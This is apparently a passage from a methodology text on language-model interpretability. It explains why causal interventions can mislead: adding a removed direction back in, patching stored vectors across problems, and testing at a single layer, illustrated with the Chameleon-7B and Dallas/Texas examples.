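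Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to repair Chameleon-7B. After removing their direction at layer 5, they added some of it back at layer 6, and navigation accuracy rose from 34% to 42%. Adding back twice as much reduced accuracy to zero. Adding the smaller amount of a random direction instead also recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation just as large, so the 8-point gain is weak evidence of what their direction represents.

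Brauer and colleagues copied stored vectors from a run on one problem into a run on another. Copying from a real run keeps each vector within the model's normal range, but the combination can still be unusual because the copied vectors and the surrounding text refer to different problems. The outcome of patching also depends on how the researcher constructs the second run and which output measure they use.

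Whether a readable word affects the answer can also depend on the layer tested. In the Dallas problem, replacing the city token's state with the one from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25. By then, the information needed for the answer had already passed to later tokens. A researcher who tested only layer 28, where "Texas" was the Jacobian lens's top word at that token, would have found no effect and missed the token's earlier influence on the answer.
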